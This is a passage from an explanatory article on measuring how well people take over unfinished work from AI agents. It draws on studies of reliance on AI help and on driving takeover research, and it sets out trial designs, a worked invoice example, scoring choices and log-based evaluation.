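| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
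|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The researchers point out a serious weakness in the first experiment. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to ensure that participants could do basic fractions. People with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers, so the AI group lost only 6 of 191 people, while the control group lost 43 of 163. Because the exclusions removed more of the weak participants from the control group, some of the gap at the end may have existed from the beginning.

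By a rough calculation, about 44 more people would have left the AI group if it had lost people at the same rate as the control group. In the extreme case that these 44 solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 must have averaged about 75%, and counting only them would remove the difference between the groups. The 44 probably solved a few, but the 17-point gap is clearly not a reliable estimate of the assistant's effect.

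In the second experiment, participants attempted three easy problems before anyone had help, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. This time the excluded shares were similar in both groups, at 11.7% and 12.9%. The researchers also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the more trustworthy one for fractions.

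The researchers counted skipped problems as unsolved, so giving up explains part of the six-point gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because among the problems people attempted, the group that had had help still solved fewer, about 79% compared with about 83% for the control group.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people later solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the results may reflect existing differences between them, as Liu and colleagues also note.

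Each fraction problem in these experiments was new, so nobody took over an unfinished task with earlier work to understand or errors to repair. The results do suggest watching whether people who take over a task abandon it or pass it straight back to the agent when it becomes difficult.

### A weaker person or a missing tool

A person may also do worse without help simply because the help was useful. Someone who normally totals columns in a spreadsheet will be slower when it fails, but this doesn't show that the spreadsheet damaged her arithmetic. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply this argument to AI and want evaluators to distinguish a person who depends on a tool from one whose abilities have changed through using it.

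They define the change in a person by comparing two histories:

effect on the person = state after one history − state after the comparison history

A takeover should be compared with performance after a different history of doing the task, because people also change through practice, tiredness and forgetting. A score that compares people only with their own earlier performance, as the Resilience Stress Test does, can't separate those changes from the effects of working with the AI agent. The comparison history can still include AI, for example if people try each problem themselves before seeing any advice.

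The missing-tool argument is a strong objection to relying on the drop in the AI group's results after the assistant was removed. It is a weaker objection to the comparison in the table, because the control group also had no assistant for the final problems. Something in the earlier session must have caused the difference between the groups, at least in the second experiment, where their dropout rates were similar.

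People who had copied answers may have learned less than the control group, rather than lost an ability they already had. The control group had just worked through 11 problems alone and seen the right answer after each mistake, and one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one. People who had copied answers missed much of this practice. Liu and colleagues warn that AI help displaces opportunities to practise.

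A milder version of the missing-tool explanation is that people who had arranged their work around the assistant may have needed a few minutes to change their method, but the test ended after three problems. The control group had a much smaller change to adjust to, because it lost only a panel of examples it had already seen.

Testing people again later would help, but a shrinking gap doesn't necessarily show that they have recovered. Suppose people who had help score ten points below the control group in the first test and four points below it a month later. They may have recovered six points, or the control group may have forgotten what it learned from practising. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how each group changed as well as the gap between them. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the assistant, so nobody knows how long the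 effect lasted.

An evaluator can separate some of these explanations by adding work that nobody has started. After the bookkeeper has finished the agent's invoices, she enters ten new ones in an empty set of accounts. So does a control group that has spent the same time entering invoices by hand. If she does as well as the control group on the new invoices but did badly on the inherited ones, the state in which the agent left the accounts is the more likely cause. If she does worse on both, she may have missed useful practice or become less persistent. The evaluator could also let half of the supervisors use the agent to look things up during the new work. If those supervisors do as well as the control group, the others probably did worse because they lacked that tool.

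### Explanations, next moves and later play

When help ends, one person may have learned the current state of the problem, while another who received the same amount of help may have learned only what to do next. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs.

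The researchers had 111 people play the end of a game with an AI assistant that would reveal the best next move on request. Each person had to send the assistant at least five messages. They then played two similar endings alone. Their score was the average number of their own discs on the 64-square board at the end of those two games.

People tended to do better alone if more of the assistant's replies had described the state of the board, such as which moves were legal (ρ = +0.227). They tended to do worse if more of its replies had named the best move (ρ = −0.243). Here ρ is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. Both relationships are weak, since each kind of reply accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in the ranking of later scores (ρ²).

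They are also correlations from an exploratory analysis. The researchers examined five kinds of reply and did not correct for multiple tests. A simple correction, multiplying each p-value by five, would raise the value for descriptions of the board from .017 to .085 and the value for best moves from .010 to .05, so neither would be clearly significant. Human and automated coders agreed only moderately about which replies described the board (a kappa of 0.51).

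Players' messages affected what the assistant told them. In a separate test using rewritten versions of real messages, a direct request for the next move made the assistant more likely to name it. A player who was already curious about the position may therefore have received more descriptions and played better later without the descriptions causing the improvement. Players who explained their own thinking did better later, and those who often asked for the solution did worse. Skill measured before the assistant appeared did not explain the link between explaining one's thinking and later play, but a general willingness to think about the board still could.

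The study also had a comparison group of 100 people who never used the assistant, which affects how the correlations should be interpreted. People using the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the comparison group. In the later games without the assistant, those who had used it averaged only 0.25 discs more than the comparison group (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). Li and colleagues therefore found no overall loss like the one in the fraction experiments.

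They then divided the assisted players by how often they had thought aloud or asked for solutions. Only those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages differed reliably from the people without AI, holding 1.78 more discs per game. People who often asked for solutions seem to have done worse for it when compared only with other assisted players, but there was no reliable sign of harm when they were compared with people who never had the assistant.

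An agent's last message before a takeover could likewise describe the state of the work or recommend the next step. The Othello results are a reason to compare these two kinds of message, though a player starting a new game doesn't take over unfinished work. An evaluator could randomly assign each bookkeeper one of the messages and then compare how well the two groups finish the invoices.

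## Combining the measures in one evaluation

An evaluator can collect most of the measures described so far in a single trial. It is harder to interpret measures that disagree, for instance when someone stops an agent within seconds and then damages its work.

### A trial from recording to follow-up

Driving researchers already have a standard trial. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator course of about 15 minutes in which a driver takes over 12 times. Before each takeover, the car drives itself for about 45 seconds while the driver searches for shapes on a screen. The car then issues a takeover request with an eight-second time budget. In eight of the takeovers, an obstacle blocks the driver's lane. In the other four, the driver can stay in the lane, so drivers don't learn to swerve whenever they hear the request. The obstacle and any traffic behind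 appear only when the car issues the request.

The researchers also tried a time budget of 5.5 seconds. Drivers reacted faster and more forcefully, but they may not have had time to understand the situation, so the researchers kept the eight-second budget. A trial with AI agents should also leave people time to think, unless the task has a deadline.

Suppose a company wants to know how well its staff take over from an agent that prepares invoices. The trial could have eight steps, which combine the driving course with the frozen work that KC and Budathoki gave to successor agents:

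1. Record the agent's run. The agent works in a copy of the company's systems, with a simulated bank and mail server. The evaluator saves the files, the accounts, the outgoing mail and the agent's log after every action.
2. Freeze the run at chosen points. One point might come halfway through an invoice, another just after a mistake, and another when only checking remains. Everyone who starts from the same point inherits identical work.
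3. Include sound, visibly failing and silently faulty states. In a visibly failing state, the agent might have stopped with an error message. In a silently faulty one, it might have charged the wrong tax without any warning. Participants know that some of the work may be wrong, but not how much.
4. Vary how closely people follow the agent. Chance decides whether a participant watches the recorded run, does another task beside it, or arrives only at the takeover.
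5. Transfer control, with a takeover request for some participants and without one for others. The evaluator decides beforehand whether the agent stops at that moment or keeps acting.
6. Log every action, including the files people open, the checks they run, the changes they make and the messages they send.
7. Score the final state blind. The assessors have a list of the planted faults, but they don't know who did the work, how closely that person had followed the agent, or how long the work took.
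8. Follow up later. An accountant closes the month on the saved copy, which may expose errors the assessors missed. The evaluator also restarts the agent from that copy to find out whether it could continue.

Schömig and colleagues leave the four takeovers without a lane change out of most of their calculations. For agent work, an evaluator has to include the sound states in the calculations, because otherwise they can't calculate d′ or recognise someone who changes everything.

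The fourth step matters because automation can leave people worse at the task than if they had worked without it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites an analysis of many earlier experiments by Onnasch and others, which found that the more of the work automation did, the better people performed in routine operation, but the worse they performed after it failed. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a study in which a second task made it harder for drivers to detect system errors. Neither result concerns AI agents, so the size of the effect may be quite different for invoices.

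Some participants will step in before the chosen point. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, discarded 16 of 513 takeovers because drivers had taken control before the request or had forgotten to press the button that switched modes. With an agent, intervening early may be the right decision, so the evaluator should note the time and let the person start from the last saved state.

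Blind scoring also has a precedent in driving research. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) had raters judge videos of 66 takeovers. In the videos, they blurred the task each driver had been doing beforehand, because the experiment compared two such tasks and the raters might have expected one group to drive worse. They also recommend telling raters the ideal solution and exactly when the takeover ends. People assessing takeovers of an invoicing task need the same information, or one will stop scoring at the last correction while another includes the email to the customer.

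The evaluator also needs at least one of the four comparisons: the whole task by hand, a fresh start, a newcomer or the agent alone. The agent-alone comparison takes the least extra work because the saved copy already exists.

### The first failure and later ones

People who have just seen an agent fail will probably watch it more closely, so an evaluator has only one chance to see how each person handles an unexpected failure.

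*Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, 2020) cites research in which drivers already familiar with takeover requests performed better and trusted the automation more. Gold also found that takeover performance depended partly on experience, and participants in the silent-defect experiment improved from the first round to the second.

Repeating a failure also gives a more reliable estimate of how a person usually performs. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that researchers need several repetitions of the same condition for this, but that people who keep seeing the same few kinds of failure become practised at them and start to predict them. An evaluator can reduce the problem by using many different faults and separating them with stretches of correct work.

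The length of those stretches may matter. *How Can I Trust You?* hypothesizes, but does not show, that drivers will monitor automation more closely as soon as it fails, then gradually relax as it works reliably again. If this also holds for AI agents, people will be more vigilant when the next fault comes after ten correct invoices than when it comes after a thousand.

The order of the tasks also needs planning. Liang and colleagues gave each driver nine takeovers, arranged in a Latin square so that every situation came equally often in each position. This keeps practice from favouring one situation, but it means that few drivers face any given situation first. If 36 employees each take over from 12 frozen states in rotating order, every state comes first for only three people. An evaluator who wants to know how people handle their first failure should use only two or three states in the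 opening position and report those results separately.

Which result matters more depends on the job. A bookkeeper whose agent fails twice a year will have almost no practice at taking over, while a repair team that receives stuck tasks all day will have plenty. Schömig and colleagues similarly advise against a practice drive if researchers want to know whether people understand a takeover request intuitively.

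### Two people and 400 invoices

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent is preparing drafts of 400 customer invoices. After it has processed 250 of them, 30 wrongly, a person takes over. Two people each do this separately from the same frozen state, and both complete the other 150 invoices correctly.

| Invented result | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the person acts | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
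| Inherited errors fixed | 10 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Sound invoices spoiled | 15 of 220 | 1 of 220 |
| Errors left at the end | 30 − 10 + 15 = 35 | 30 − 28 + 1 = 3 |

Person A acts 12 times as fast as Person B but leaves almost 12 times as many errors. If A had left the first 250 invoices alone, only 30 errors would have remained, fewer than A actually left. As long as the invoices remain drafts, B's slower start adds less than four minutes of working time, and B is clearly the better choice for the job.

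Now suppose that the agent is also emailing faulty invoices from another batch to customers, and that it continues until the person acts. Nobody can recall these emails. If the agent sends r faulty invoices a minute, the total number of faulty invoices is

A: 35 + r × ⅓

B: 3 + r × 4

At ten a minute, A's total is about 38 and B's is 43, so A now does better. The two are equal when

35 + r/3 = 3 + 4r

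32 = 11r/3

r = 96/11, or about 8.7 a minute

B's care is worth the delay only below this break-even rate, because above it A's speed makes up for the damage. The calculation treats every faulty invoice as equally harmful. If a faulty invoice that has reached a customer does three times as much harm as a faulty draft, the break-even rate falls to about 2.9 a minute.

Even when the agent is sending quickly, people don't need to correct invoices as hastily as A. Someone could stop the agent after 20 seconds and then take as long as B to make the corrections. About three faulty invoices would go out in the first 20 seconds and three errors would remain in the drafts, about six in total. This is a better result than A's or B's at any sending rate above zero, provided that stopping the agent is safe.

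### One index or separate scores

A manager who sees four rows of results for each person may want a single score. The simplest way to get one is to put each result on a scale, multiply it by a weight and add everything up. The choice of scales can matter just as much as the choice of weights.

Take the version in which the agent sends nothing. Let the speed score fall from 100 for an instant response to 0 after five minutes, which gives A 93 points and B 20. The evaluator gives speed a weight of 30% and quality 70%, and can measure quality in two reasonable ways:

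| Measure of quality | A's quality | B's quality | A's index | B's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 400 invoices that are correct | 91 | 99 | 92 | 75 |
| Errors fixed minus invoices spoiled, as a share of the 30 inherited errors | −17 | 90 | 16 | 69 |

A scores higher with the first measure and B with the second, although neither the work nor the weights have changed. The first measure gives the two people similar scores because most of the 400 invoices were never in doubt. Readers therefore can't judge an index from its published weights alone.

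Driving researchers have built several similar composite scores. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, list three proposed to avoid relying on a single measure. One is the Take-Over Performance Score, which Radlmayr, Ratter and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Take-Overs in Level 3 Automated Driving*. Another approach, in *Quantifying Take-Over Quality*, compares a driver's path with a computer-optimised one and scores safety and comfort separately instead of combining them into one number. The safety score is a weighted sum of several measures.

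The rating by Naujoks and colleagues, also on Xu and colleagues' list, avoids adding things up. Trained raters watch a takeover and give it a number from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrollable), starting with the worst possibility:

- A collision, leaving the road or losing control means a 10.
- If none of these happened but the driver endangered someone, the rating is 7 to 9.
- If there was no danger but the driver made an error, such as changing lanes without a glance in the mirror, it is normally 4 to 6.
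- Small imprecisions, such as steering with one hand, normally mean a 2 or 3.

A driver who brakes smoothly, signals correctly and then hits another car gets a 10, the worst rating. In an ordinary average, the smooth braking and the signal would partly make up for the crash. The same problem can arise in agent work. Suppose someone fixes all 30 faulty invoices without spoiling any others, but emails the customers' bank details to a stranger. If this person gets perfect scores on nine measures and a zero on the tenth, the average is 90%, which is far too high for such a takeover. The evaluator should list such failures before the trial and count the takeover as failed if any of them occurs.

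An evaluator who combines several takeovers may reintroduce averaging. Nine ratings of 1 and one of 10 average 1.9, which looks like a slight imprecision. The evaluator therefore has to report the number of disqualifying failures beside any average.

Naujoks and colleagues rate the driver, the car and the situation together, so a rating of 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the driver did badly. They count hard braking as an error even when the car leaves the driver too little time to avoid it. Similarly, good bookkeepers will take over poorly from an agent that hides its mistakes. A company can use such scores to choose an agent, but it shouldn't use them in performance reviews.

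The expert ratings correlated more strongly with how people drove than with how soon they started. The correlation was 0.67 with peak sideways acceleration, but at most 0.33 with any measure of how quickly they started. The three raters agreed fairly well on the broad categories (an average kappa of 0.67), but their ratings differed by more than three points in six of the 66 takeovers, so even a carefully defined rating depends partly on the rater's opinion.

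Separate scores are more useful than a single index for finding out what to improve. In one test of their course, Schömig and colleagues gave 20 drivers an extra warning light in the side mirror. With the light, drivers took over faster when there was traffic behind them, but the quality of their takeovers didn't change. An index would have shown a modest overall improvement without showing that it was all in speed. Liang and colleagues also kept reaction times, drivers' own ratings and measured driving separate. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, whereas takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what drivers could manage and what the task demanded.

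The main argument against a profile is that it lets people choose the result they like. If an agent has ten scores, the company selling it can advertise the two on which it came first. Readers comparing ten scores also weight them in their heads, less consistently than a formula would. The evaluator can prevent some of this by naming one main measure and the disqualifying failures before anyone takes part.

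Some decisions do need a single number. A company that can buy only one of two agents has to rank them, and a test for new staff needs a pass mark. Driving research doesn't supply that mark, since Radlmayr notes that no specific thresholds separate a good takeover from a bad one. The most defensible way to get a single number is to add up the consequences in a common unit. The formulas for A and B count faulty invoices, and the sending rate determines how much a minute's delay adds. When the agent has stopped, delay adds no errors, though an evaluator who uses money as the unit can still include the cost of the person's time. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then dispute a fact, such as how much harm a faulty invoice does, instead of whether speed should have a 30% weight.

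### What ordinary logs can supply

Companies that already use agents have records of real takeovers. These records cost much less than a trial, but their contents vary a great deal. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a service in which an automated browser session can ask a person for help, for example to log in. The person opens the live page, does what is needed and selects "Done" or "Failed". The service can also provide how long the handoff took and a reason if it fails or times out.

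"Done" reflects the person's own judgment, so someone who ships an order to the wrong address without noticing will still select it. "Failed" is ambiguous too. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the person reviews a shopping cart and selects "Failed" if it should not go to checkout. Correctly rejecting a bad order would then count as a failed intervention.

Cloudflare also describes a simpler method that includes a small check of the result. After asking someone to log in, the program waits until the page contains a username, which confirms the login regardless of what the person believes. An evaluator can add similar checks for other tasks, such as comparing the order's address with the customer's file, but they catch only faults that somebody has thought of.

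hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025), a short practitioner's guide, recommends following the case until the user's need is resolved or the session ends. It advises logging why the agent handed over, what information it passed on, how long the user waited, what the person did, how the case ended, and whether the person had enough context. For a customer with a wrong invoice, the record would continue past the employee's "Done" to the corrected invoice. A session can end before the need is resolved, however, so the evaluator should also link it to any later complaint.

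Such logs can show how long people take to stop an agent, how often they hand control back and which tasks cause trouble, but not how many silent defects everybody missed, because nobody recorded them. To estimate that number, the evaluator can have experts inspect a random sample of tasks in which no one intervened. If they find faults in 4 of 50 tasks, an estimated 8% of all tasks without an intervention contain a missed fault, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%.

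Logs are also a poor basis for comparing employees, since the most experienced person may receive the hardest cases.

### Cost, privacy and working to the score

A full trial is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, an evaluator needs about 64 people in each. At two hours per person, that is 256 hours of paid time before any scoring. The assessors also need preparation, which Naujoks and colleagues estimate at about three hours of training and two more to check that the raters agree with each other.

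Schömig and colleagues consider ten people per condition a reasonable minimum for economic reasons, though they acknowledge that the number should be calculated from the expected effect. With ten people in each of two separate groups, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. That may be enough to identify a very bad handover screen, but it can't show that two decent screens are equally good. For a company with little money, testing fewer conditions is a safer way to save than testing fewer people in each. The company can also reuse the recorded runs, at least with new participants. If an agent's mistakes are minor, such as errors in lunch orders, even a small trial may cost more than the mistakes do.

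The privacy objection is harder to answer. A complete log contains customers' names and messages, along with a minute-by-minute account of how an employee works. A trial can use invented customers, but it still records how employees work. The evaluator can replace employees' names with codes, delete the screen recordings after scoring and report only group results, though in a team of four, colleagues may still work out who was unusually slow. For ordinary logs, a company can keep the time and type of each action and discard the content. Without the content, it can't judge whether an intervention was right, so it should ask for consent to keep full records of a small sample.

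People may also change how they work to improve their scores. Employees who know that the company rewards fast responses will behave like Person A. If the company counts only the errors left at the end, they may spend a whole morning on one invoice or pass the difficult ones to a colleague. Companies that make agents have similar incentives, because an agent that never asks for help has an excellent handoff rate. This is one reason to follow the advice on hamel.dev and track the quality of handoffs as well.

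Pairing measures makes them harder to game. An employee can fix more errors by changing every doubtful invoice, but will then also spoil more correct ones. Using new faults in each round keeps people from memorising the answers, and hidden checks also help. These precautions will work less well if someone's bonus depends on the result. The evaluator can look for distortion by comparing the trial with the random inspections of everyday work. If employees catch most faults in the trial but miss most of them in the inspections, the trial is measuring how they behave when they know they are being scored.
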